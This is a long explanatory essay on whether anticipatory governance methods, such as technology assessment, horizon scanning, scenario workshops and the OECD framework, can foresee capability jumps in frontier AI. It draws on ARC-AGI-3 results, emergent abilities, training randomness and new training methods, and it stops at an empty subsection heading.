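# Can anticipatory governance methods foresee capability jumps in frontier AI?

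## Anticipatory governance and capability jumps

Anticipatory governance is an approach to science policy in which a society builds its capacity to manage a new technology while people can still steer it. Its practitioners combine foresight, public engagement, and work alongside scientists in laboratories. Scholars developed the approach in the 2000s, mainly through work on nanotechnology, drawing on the older methods of technology assessment, horizon scanning and scenario workshops. Policymakers have since applied it to artificial intelligence. The OECD's *Steering AI's future* (2025), for example, applies the five elements of the organisation's anticipatory governance framework to AI.

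Anticipatory governance methods are hard to apply to AI because its abilities sometimes arrive suddenly. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of AI, released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The leading models then scored below 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to a foundation post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). This is an example of a capability jump, a gain in what AI models can do that is large relative to the earlier trend and happens over a short time or a small increase in scale.

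Whether the methods of science policy could have foreseen such jumps, or could foresee the next ones, depends partly on what the methods' inventors wanted from them.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem facing anyone who tries to govern a technology early. A new technology is easy to redirect because few people have a stake in it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say which way it should go. By the time the harms are plain, firms and customers depend on the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

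Collingridge still saw ways to control technology, though later writers have mostly neglected them. The remedies that Genus and Stirling list from his work include keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies whose errors people can correct, and making experts less dogmatic. On this view, a system of many small units leaves a society freer than a system of a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure.

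Experience since 1980 has also eased the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, points out that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A new engine or factory process still emits substances whose chemistry regulators understand, so they can judge the risk before damage occurs. Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse, but their operators have built in many layers of redundant protection. The article finds the dilemma hardest to resolve where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people respond to an invention, and where the technology consists of "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities. General-purpose AI models closely fit that last description.

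### Three methods of looking ahead

Technology assessment is a study, often for a parliament or government, of what a technology can do and what effects it may have. Assessors address the knowledge side of the dilemma by trying to work out a technology's consequences before they occur. Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, distinguish an "instrumental" type, in which experts do the analysis, from a "discursive" type, in which members of the public deliberate too. The classic procedure runs from a political request through expert panels and a written report to hearings and perhaps legislation. The need for a request is a handicap where speed matters, because somebody in politics must already have noticed the technology. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, formal technology assessment has rarely guided collective decisions about risk in advance,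 and has drifted towards easier questions or mere procedure.

Horizon scanning is a structured search, usually by an expert panel, for little-known developments that could become important. Noticing a technology while it is still obscure leaves more time to steer it while that is still easy. Panels look for weak signals, which are early and ambiguous evidence that something important may be developing. Typically, each member proposes topics, then everyone scores the whole list anonymously for novelty and likely importance, sees how the group voted, discusses the results and scores again. Repeated anonymous rounds with feedback are called the Delphi method, and they keep senior or loud members from dominating. A panel usually publishes a shortlist with a paragraph or two on each topic, and seldom attaches dates or probabilities.

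A scenario workshop is a meeting in which participants build or discuss several plausible futures to test plans against them. Organisers often take two large uncertainties, such as how fast a technology improves and how few firms control it, and combine them to get four different worlds. Participants then ask how a proposed law or investment would fare in each. The organisers accept that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, as Collingridge's dilemma holds, and look for plans that would work anyway, which is close to his own advice to keep options open. Nobody claims that any one scenario will happen, and a group that writes enough of them will get one roughly right, so a scenario that resembles later events is weak evidence of foresight.

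### From the Office of Technology Assessment to nanotechnology

In 1972, the US Congress created by law the first permanent institution for technology assessment, the Office of Technology Assessment. The office operated from 1974 until Congress abolished it in 1995. Its charter called for "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Guston and Sarewitz argue that little of this early assessment survived in practice. In their account, scientists and firms decided what to make, and assessors advised society on how to cope with it.

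European parliaments set up their own offices, partly on the American model, and some went further. In the Netherlands in the 1980s and 1990s, practitioners of constructive technology assessment fed their findings back to designers, so that social effects became one more design requirement. Danish organisers brought lay people into consensus conferences. These efforts shared the idea that an assessment has more influence if it reaches the people building a technology before they finish.

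Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the atomic scale, gave American scholars the chance to try this from the start. The federal government was directing more than $400 million to the field in fiscal year 2001 and promising sweeping benefits, while the entrepreneur Bill Joy warned of disaster from machines that copy themselves. Guston and Sarewitz proposed putting social scientists into the research programmes, which they called real-time technology assessment. But they used the phrase "anticipatory governance" for something that cannot be done, because the development of technology is, in their view, largely unpredictable.

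Over the following decade, the opposing side took up the phrase. The National Science Foundation funded a network of researchers on nanotechnology in society, and David Guston became the best-known advocate of anticipatory governance. His article *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), which reviews the early history of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, defines it as "a broad-based capacity extended through society" to manage emerging technologies while that is still possible. He divides this capacity into foresight, engagement and integration. It does not include prediction, and one of the main disputes is whether a method without prediction can help with sudden jumps.

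### Language models and scaling laws

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, repeatedly adjusting the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. A common rule of thumb is that it equals six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²³ operations.

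More compute makes for better prediction, and it does so with surprising regularity. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, training data and computing power. One widely used form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the error that no amount of training removes, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate A, B and the two exponents from a series of small models, then calculate the error of a far larger one before anybody pays to train it. With an exponent α of 0.3, for instance, ten times as many parameters cut the term A/N^α in half.

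A government can't use this forecast alone to predict whether a model will be able to multiply, write a working program or break into a computer network, because L is an average over all sorts of text and nothing in the formula represents those abilities. Developers measure such abilities with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which they score and compare models. Some benchmark scores are irregular even though scaling laws are regular, and a good part of the argument over foresight is about how to predict the scores from the laws.

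### Where jumps come from

Greater scale is the most familiar source of capability jumps. After the Transformer network design was published in 2017, developers could improve language models for years by adding data and compute without changing the design. *ARC-AGI-3* dates the dominance of this approach to 2019–2024. Larger models gained some abilities that smaller ones had barely shown, such as arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020).

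A new training method can also produce a jump, even where making models larger has not helped. In ARC-AGI-1, a 2019 predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Models trained only to predict text did poorly on it regardless of size, and the newest ones still did in March 2026. Scores rose when OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering.

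Capabilities can also jump when people make better use of an existing model, without changing its parameters, through prompts, tools or the surrounding software, which engineers call a harness. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, from July 2026, describes such a jump for GPT-5.6 Sol. The ARC Prize Foundation had seen a more extreme case before releasing the benchmark. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% inside a harness from researchers at Duke. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

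An idea can take more than one of these routes. One example is chain-of-thought, the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it began as outside research on prompting GPT-3, became an internal project at OpenAI under the names Q\* and Strawberry, and reached the public as o1.

How easily a capability jump can be foreseen depends on what causes it. A large increase in scale is hard to hide because it requires chip orders and data centres. But a company may keep a new training method to itself until it releases the product, and anyone can build a better harness (the software around a model) months after the model's release.

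### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

Each game in ARC-AGI-3 shows the player a grid of coloured cells and offers a handful of actions. The foundation tested every game on ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two of them finished. The foundation scores a model on how few actions it needs compared with a human baseline. If people take h actions to complete a level and the model takes a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap. It scores nothing for a level it fails to complete, and later levels count for more.

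The table tracks the leading scores, using figures from the release paper and from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – | ARC Prize |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – | ARC Prize |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
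| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Mowshowitz |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long sessions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the most widely shared comparison in September, 99.9% against 7.8%, because the two figures come from different setups. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none" scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, 34 points above its best result in the standard setup.

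The scores in the standard column still jump, though. The best score rose by about seven points between March and early July, then by 55 in the next eight weeks. Some of that steepness comes from the scoring rule, since a model that needs twice as many actions as a person earns only 25% for the level. The models' behaviour also changed abruptly. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, and called GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change". The scores cannot show how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from new training.

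The ability also spread quickly. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won the foundation's separate ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with a score of 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline.

### Levels of foresight

"They saw it coming" can mean very different things, and a fair test has to separate them. There are three levels of foresight, each harder than the one before:

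1. naming the topic, for example "AI that learns unfamiliar tasks";
2. naming the specific ability, for example "playing new games without instructions, as efficiently as people";
3. giving the ability's date with a probability, for example "a 70% chance by March 2027".

A warning that comes true is a hit, an event that nobody warned of is a miss, and a warning that does not come true is a false alarm. Hits mean little on their own. Suppose a panel lists 100 topics and ten important developments follow, eight of them on the list. The panel caught 80% of the developments, but 92 of its 100 warnings were false alarms, and a minister who acted on all of them would have wasted most of the effort. Lead time, the interval between a warning and the event, matters just as much, because a legislature can do little with a week's notice.

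ARC-AGI-3 shows that the same people can get one part of a forecast right and another wrong. The foundation that built the test identified both the topic and the ability months before any model had it. But it misjudged how models would succeed. It expected them to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game, whereas in the adapted setup GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, said that progress had been twice as fast as he forecast, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). The games had been out for five to six months, which implies that he had expected this progress to take about a year.

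Even that verdict depends on the test setup. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the test in September using the adapted setup, but in the standard setup the best model was still some 30 points short in November, so a forecast of about a year could still prove right. Unless a forecaster specifies the test and its conditions beforehand, anyone scoring the forecast can later choose the setup that makes it look right or wrong.

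## The view that anticipation prepares institutions and need not predict

David Guston, Daniel Sarewitz, Daniel Barben, Erik Fisher and Cynthia Selin, who developed anticipatory governance largely through the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, hold that a society can prepare for a technology without knowing what it will turn out to do. They would object to anyone scoring their work as a set of forecasts. In *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Guston (2010) traces "anticipation" to Latin words for taking hold of something beforehand, and denies that it means the same as "predict" or "foresee". The capacity he defines in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* "can act on a variety of inputs". A forecast could be one of those inputs, but the definition does not require it to be right.

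### The case against relying on prediction

In 1976 Harvey Brooks, a founder of research on science policy, wrote that technology assessment should ideally forecast the full range of a technology's consequences, with probabilities, and leave the choice to politicians. Sarewitz (2011), in *Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, thinks this approach was bound to disappoint because it expected politicians to base controversial decisions on probabilities that nobody could verify. He also points to the years after the Second World War, when American officials, firms and universities chose which sciences to advance. Their choices led to revolutions in computing and molecular biology that nobody had designed beforehand but that weren't accidents either. Sarewitz would rather examine who makes such choices, and on what assumptions, than guess where they lead.

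Guston and Sarewitz add that people already cope well with events they can't predict. Nobody can forecast an individual hurricane far in advance, but building codes, land-use planning and emergency plans greatly reduce the damage. The US Federal Reserve changes interest rates a little at a time and watches the effect. They argue that such methods succeed without predicting the future, as long as somebody monitors the system closely.

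Much of public policy works this way, so the argument deserves to be taken seriously, but both examples are easier cases than AI. Engineers who write building codes have long records of wind speeds, so they know roughly how strong a storm to build for even though they can't say when it will come. Nobody has a comparable record for capability jumps. Small adjustments suit a system that changes slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes, but during the eight-week jump on ARC-AGI-3, even an agency that monitored the scores perfectly would have had little time to adjust.

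### Foresight, engagement and integration

The Arizona centre ran separate activities for each of the three capacities. For foresight, it created NanoFutures, a collection of short descriptions of imaginary products in the style of technical sales literature. One described a brain chip that feeds information to its owner during rest. Another described a prison without bars, in which a radio signal activates a drug inside any prisoner who crosses the boundary. The writers left out the social consequences so that readers would raise their own concerns.

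To engage the public, the centre held the National Citizens' Technology Forum in March 2008. Lay people at six sites across the United States spent a month discussing nanotechnology and human enhancement. Sarewitz reports that nearly all of them were optimistic about emerging technologies before and after the forum, but they became more worried about risks and unequal access, and more doubtful about the value of enhancement.

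Integration means close collaboration between social scientists and the people doing the research. The centre's main integration project trained ten doctoral students to carry out twenty laboratory studies in North America, Western Europe and East Asia, using a framework that Erik Fisher and two colleagues had devised. The students worked with their hosts as well as observing them, and Guston reports that some scientists changed their laboratory practice.

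Barben, Fisher and colleagues (2008), in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*, argued that institutions have to build the three capacities together. Guston's experience supports this, because a citizens' panel needs scenarios to discuss, and scenario writers need scientists to check their work. This takes time. According to Sarewitz, the centre spent much of its first two years setting up networks and winning its partners' trust.

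Integration is the capacity most likely to reveal a capability jump early, since developers see the results of a new training method before outsiders do. But it depends on developers letting outsiders in, and a company with a trade secret has good reason not to. Stilgoe and Guston note in *Responsible research and innovation* that integration work has often relied on volunteers from a narrow group, such as academic scientists and engineers.

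### The parts of real-time technology assessment

Guston and Sarewitz's 2002 proposal for real-time technology assessment has four parts, which researchers carry out at the same time:

1. In analogical case studies, they look at how people responded to comparable inventions. For artificial cells, they might study medical implants, or genetically modified organisms, which the public received differently in medicine and in farming.
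2. In research program mapping, they search publications and interview scientists to learn who is working on what, and repeat the exercise to spot trends.
3. In communication and early warning, they analyse media coverage and survey public attitudes. Suppose engineers plan to release tiny crystals that float in the air and trap pollution. A survey could show early on that people are afraid of breathing them in.
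4. In technology assessment and choice, they study possible effects, bring scientists and lay people together to work through scenarios, and record whether the research changes as a result.

By 2011, Sarewitz's version of the scheme had stopped listing the case studies separately and had made the assessment of what participants had learned a separate part.

The "early warning" here mostly concerns public fear and opposition. Only the mapping is meant to show what the technology itself may soon do, and its success with AI would depend on how openly developers work. A search of publications would have found the early research on chain-of-thought prompting but not OpenAI's internal project, though an interview with the right person might have revealed that project.

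### Plausibility instead of probability

Proponents of this view choose futures to discuss by whether they are plausible, without judging how probable they are. Selin (2014), in *Negotiating Plausibility*, gives two reasons. The past is a poor guide to a new technology, so assigning a probability would imply more knowledge than anyone has. Scientists also tend to dismiss wild speculation as impossible, which ends the discussion before it reaches any real choice. A plausible future is one that informed people can't reject out of hand, and Selin considers that enough to start a serious conversation.

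To establish this, the NanoFutures team asked scientists whether each product was possible within current understanding, and had colleagues at Georgia Tech search the scientific literature for related work. One product was a tattoo whose owner could change the design by using a magnet to move magnetic ink under the skin. An engineer worked through the equations for particles in a magnetic field and showed that the magnet would pull the ink straight out. The team dropped the product, and the engineer proposed a removable tattoo instead.

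Such checks are harder for AI. The engineer could settle the matter because physicists know how magnetic particles move, whereas scaling laws don't predict which tasks a larger model will be able to do. Experts who vet an AI scenario therefore have to rely on their sense of what is realistic, which is based on the trend that a jump would break. Selin's team had a partial remedy. When scientists objected that nobody was doing such work, the facilitator asked whether the product would function if researchers overcame one technical hurdle. An AI workshop can likewise ask what would follow if models gained a certain ability, without settling how likely that is.

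The project did make some predictions. Selin's scientists also drew up roadmaps with estimated dates for the breakthroughs each product needed, and anyone could check those dates later.

*Understanding “plausibility”* (2019) reports no consensus on what plausibility means or how to apply it. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, question whether planners have to choose between the two ideas. That doubt seems right. If two futures are equally plausible but one has a 50% chance of happening and the other a 1% chance, both belong in a discussion, but a finance minister should not spend the same amount on preparing for each.

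### The OECD framework

The OECD has taken the idea from university laboratories to governments. Its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international cooperation. Foresight and engagement come from the older scheme, but the OECD puts much more weight on regulation, including "sandboxes" in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision.

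Strategic intelligence, the element closest to foresight, is the OECD's term for usable knowledge about where a technology may go and what effects it may have. Governments first scan for weak signals, then judge how much concern a technology deserves and whether it is ready for intervention. They then assess its risks and possible futures with a wider range of experts and members of the public. The OECD justifies the effort partly by noting that the release of generative AI "took many by surprise", but it doesn't claim that these steps would have prevented the surprise.

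When the OECD applied the framework to AI in February 2025, it divided strategic intelligence into monitoring and foresight. Its main example of monitoring is the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses machine learning to find news reports of harms and hazards involving AI. The OECD acknowledges that relying on the media probably makes the data incomplete and unrepresentative. A more basic limit for foreseeing jumps is that the monitor mostly registers an ability after someone has used it and a journalist has reported it.

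In a foresight exercise, an OECD expert group reviewed the literature, consulted experts and the public, and identified 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 possible risks and 66 possible policy responses. The risks include more sophisticated cyberattacks and the failure of institutions to keep up with AI. These are topics without dates or probabilities, so they reach only the easiest level of foresight. The OECD would accept that description, because it says strategic foresight does not aim to "get the future right". Yet its list of foresight methods includes trend extrapolation and expert surveys that produce timelines. In practice, it treats forecasts as one input among several, as Guston's definition allows.

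### Whether the method can fail

Suppose a ministry pays for a workshop that produces four scenarios. The organisers can claim success if one of them resembles later events, and otherwise reply that they never meant to predict anything. If a harm occurs, they can say the participants had at least practised for it, and if none occurs, that the workshop may have prevented it. If every outcome counts in the method's favour, the ministry cannot tell a useful programme from a waste of money.

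Supporters reply that the ministry should look at what people did with the exercise. Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) argue in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* that if a team of AI developers foresees a harm and prevents it, the anticipation has succeeded even though the forecast turns out wrong. They would judge a team by how it carried out and documented its foresight, whether it acted on the results, and what it had planned in case harm occurred anyway.

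A forecast of a preventable harm can lead people to prevent it, so it shouldn't be scored like a weather forecast. This argument is much weaker for forecasts of capabilities. A civil servant who predicts that models will soon find serious software flaws by themselves doesn't usually stop a company from training such a model, so the prediction can be scored by whether the ability appears. The argument also leaves a problem for evaluators, because a harm that a team prevented looks the same afterwards as one that was never going to happen. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs a comparison, such as a similar product that another company released without the safeguard.

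Guston and Sarewitz proposed a test that their method could fail. Assessors and a laboratory first write a scenario of where the research is heading. Scientists and lay people then discuss it and develop alternatives. The scientists record their later decisions in interviews or diaries, and the assessors check whether the outcome looks more like one of the alternatives than like the original. If the laboratory carries on as before, the exercise has failed to influence it. A change of direction would be weaker evidence that the exercise worked, since new results or grants can also cause one. In a stronger test, many laboratories would write down their plans, a randomly chosen subset would take part in the discussions, and assessors would compare all the laboratories a few years later.

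The evidence for this view is limited so far. Guston reports that one team, which was developing a device to detect disease before symptoms appear, changed the focus of its research because of a scenario workshop. Together with the changes in laboratory practice, this suggests that the method can affect research choices. But the reports come from the people who ran the programme, and Guston gives no comparison with laboratories outside it.

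There is even less evidence that the programme made institutions readier. Guston concedes that the centre's job was to demonstrate these methods, not to put them fully into operation, and asks who would run a citizens' forum with the aim of directly influencing policy. An evaluator could still measure readiness by sending several agencies, without notice, a realistic but invented report of a new AI ability and timing how long each takes to find someone who can test the claim, establish who has authority to act, and reach a decision. If agencies with years of foresight work were no faster than the others, that would count heavily against the view.

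### What a society can prepare without a forecast

Guston and Sarewitz's hurricane example leaves out evacuation, which requires a forecast of where and when a storm will hit. Building codes protect people without that forecast. Preparations for AI also differ in how much foresight they need.

| What planners need to know | Examples of preparations |
|---|---|
| Only that surprises will occur | Channels for reporting incidents; staff who can test models; legal power to obtain information from developers; clear authority in an emergency |
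| Which ability is coming | Repairing the software flaws that a model could exploit; writing a test for a dangerous skill; redesigning examinations that a model could pass |
| Which ability, and roughly when | Timing a large purchase, a retraining programme or the start of a new rule |

The case for anticipation without prediction is strongest for general preparations. For example, an agency with its own testing staff will learn of a new ability sooner, whatever it is. Critics of anticipatory governance also want such flexible institutions, but doubt that imagining futures does much to create them.

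Someone has to name a particular ability before an institution can protect against it, and scenarios can help with this even without probabilities. A workshop on AI systems that find software flaws might persuade a hospital network to replace its oldest computers. If the replacement is cheap or overdue anyway, the network doesn't need to know how likely the scenario is. But the probability matters a great deal if the network has to choose between new computers and new ambulances.

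Plausible scenarios offer little help with measures that depend on timing. A government that retrains its translators ten years before machines can do their work wastes most of the money, but if it waits until two years afterwards, many of them will already be unemployed. It needs a dated forecast to choose the year, with some indication of how reliable that forecast is.

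## The view that specific capabilities arrive without warning

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, then at the AI company Anthropic, argues that nobody can know a model's particular skills until it has been trained and tested. The paper accepts that scaling laws predict a model's overall error very well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, agrees about timing, stating that researchers "cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge". If this view is right, a horizon-scanning panel might name the topic of a coming jump, but it could not name the ability or predict when it would arrive.

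### Smooth error and abrupt abilities

Ganguli and colleagues compared models that share a design but differ in size. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was right 8% of the time, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, 80%. Anyone who tested only the smaller models would have seen almost no improvement with size. The 8% result hinted at the jump, but only to someone who had a model of that size and tested it on addition.

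DeepMind's Gopher models followed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. Google's program-writing models improved very little as they grew a hundredfold. When their size then doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of their programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13%.

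Such jumps can coexist with a smooth scaling law because L is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a three-digit sum. A model that goes from getting those tokens wrong to getting them all right might cut its error on each by 5 units, which would lower L by 0.000005, too little to notice on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a particular day.

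They also think that predictable improvement in general performance makes surprises more frequent. A company can justify the cost of building a larger model because scaling laws predict that it will be better in general, even though the company doesn't know which skills it will gain.

Even after training a model, developers can't be sure what it can do, because people can type anything into it and developers can test only what they think of. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, adapted GPT-3 to tell adventure stories. Players soon found inputs that made it discuss any subject they liked, which gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities.

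### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Scores stay close to chance up to some scale and then rise well above chance, so extrapolating from the smaller models gives the wrong answer. According to a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 such abilities. The scale at which these abilities appear varies widely.

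| Ability | Model family | Parameters when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Mathematical word problems, with chain-of-thought | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering truthfully where people often hold false beliefs | Gopher | 280 billion |
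| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

A panel could hardly have guessed this order from how difficult people find the tasks. The thresholds can also change. Wei and colleagues point out that better training data can make an ability appear in a smaller model, and the two kinds of long addition in the table show how much the training method matters.

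The last row is also a case of experts misjudging what a model lacked. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on this test, Word in Context. Its developers suspected this was because the model reads text in only one direction, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google's PaLM also reads in only one direction, but it later beat guessing when Google enlarged it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters. GPT-3's developers made their mistake even though they knew their model better than any outside panel could have.

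Wei and colleagues acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains, a point others have since developed into an argument for forecasting. They thought this did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks.

### The part played by chance

A model's parameters start as random numbers before training. A number called the seed determines these values and often the order of the training text. Large models are expensive to train, so developers usually train only one of each size, and most published graphs show results from a single seed.

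In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each of several sizes on addition problems with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models grew gradually with model size, while the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

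If p is the share of runs that succeed, s their average score and f the average score of the failures, the average over all runs is

p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose that, at any given size, some models score 100% on a task and the rest score 0%. If the share scoring 100% rises from 40% to 60% as models get larger, the average score rises by only 20 points, but the typical model's score goes from 0% to 100%. Someone who trains one model of each size will probably see the sudden change and miss the gradual one.

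The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring alone did not create them. The researchers also found the split in a real language model, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, then retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies never learned to answer in the required format and scored near zero, while others reached 25% or more. A version with three times as many parameters consistently learned the format from the same mixture.

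Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside language models for the cause of sudden gains in capability. They used Pythia, an open family of models with saved copies from many points in training, and studied ten training runs with different random starts at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model reads a string of symbols, then the same string without its last symbol, and must supply the missing symbol. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did, but at different points in training. Larger models generally learned sooner. In the run the researchers plotted, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

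That moment coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. A model has many attention "heads", each with its own pattern. To complete the repeated string, one head had to attend to the previous token and another had to find the matching place in the first string and copy from it. Baherwani and colleagues took the patterns of up to 16 heads from a copy of the model that could do the task and inserted them into the last copy that could not. This recovered most of the missing performance, which is good evidence that the patterns caused the jump.

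They also trained models on artificial grids in which each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The models learned steadily when the rows were short but made no progress in 10,000 training steps when the rows had 512 cells, although the rule was equally simple. When the researchers steered attention towards the right cells, learning began almost at once. A model that lacks only one attention pattern can therefore have the same flat training curve as a model that will never learn the task.

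All this work concerns small models and simple tasks, and the evidence from larger models is mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the order of the training text stayed the same. But in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion parameters differed by only 0.5 points. That figure is an average over many tasks, which would be fairly steady even if individual abilities varied. Since larger models succeed more reliably, chance probably matters most for tasks a model can barely do. Nobody has tested this on the largest models, because it would mean paying for the same training run many times.

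### New training methods, prompts and tools

Extending a graph of scores against model size assumes that everything else stays the same, but developers keep changing other factors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training after the initial phase and from extra computing power when models are used.

Reasoning models such as o1 are the clearest example. In OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rises as smoothly as a scaling law with both the amount of training in reasoning and the time it has to think. But nobody had plotted these quantities for earlier models, so an outsider with perfect data on model size would have had no curve to extend.

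The consequences showed on ARC-AGI-1, the puzzle test on which larger models had barely improved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the best score rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. At the earlier pace, going from 5% to 75.7% would have taken more than fifty years.

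The comparison somewhat overstates o3's advantage, because OpenAI had trained it on the test's public practice puzzles. The version OpenAI released in April 2025 was also different. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, and no more than 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Even so, 41% is eight times GPT-4o's score.

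People who knew about o1 had little reason to expect this. The model did very well in mathematics, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* describes its scores on the puzzles as "only modest". According to *OpenAI's o3* (2024), from the newsletter Interconnects, many astute observers had seen 2024 as a year of consolidation until OpenAI previewed o3 in the last weeks of the year.

A graph of performance against model size also doesn't show gains from better prompts and harnesses, such as the gain Opus 4.6 made on one ARC-AGI-3 game. Testing such techniques on small models first can also mislead researchers. Wei and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models of about 100 billion parameters, so a researcher who tested it on a small model would have had good reason to abandon it.

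*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent jump, in computer security. It calls Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, a "step-change" in turning software flaws into working attacks. On one new benchmark, the model completed about ten times as many tasks as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and that the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. A panel with a full description of that training might still have failed to predict the skill.

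### What the view implies for an expert panel

Anonymous rounds of voting help when some panel members know something the others don't, but they can't produce information that no member has. If the only evidence is that a series of small models all fail at a task, members who agree that success is far off are all relying on the same results, so their agreement adds no evidence.

Wei and colleagues suggest looking for future abilities among the tasks that models currently fail. They mention dozens in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. A panel that predicted success on every one of these tasks would certainly get some right, but it could not tell which ones models would soon be able to do.

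On this view, experts would do better to test each new model as soon as it exists, on many kinds of task, using several prompts for each, and to treat any failures as provisional. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results depend so heavily on the prompt and the examples that it is difficult to prove a model cannot do something. Successes can be just as hard to measure. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public benchmark for this kind of attack was hard enough to show the full extent of the model's skill.

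### Evidence other than model size

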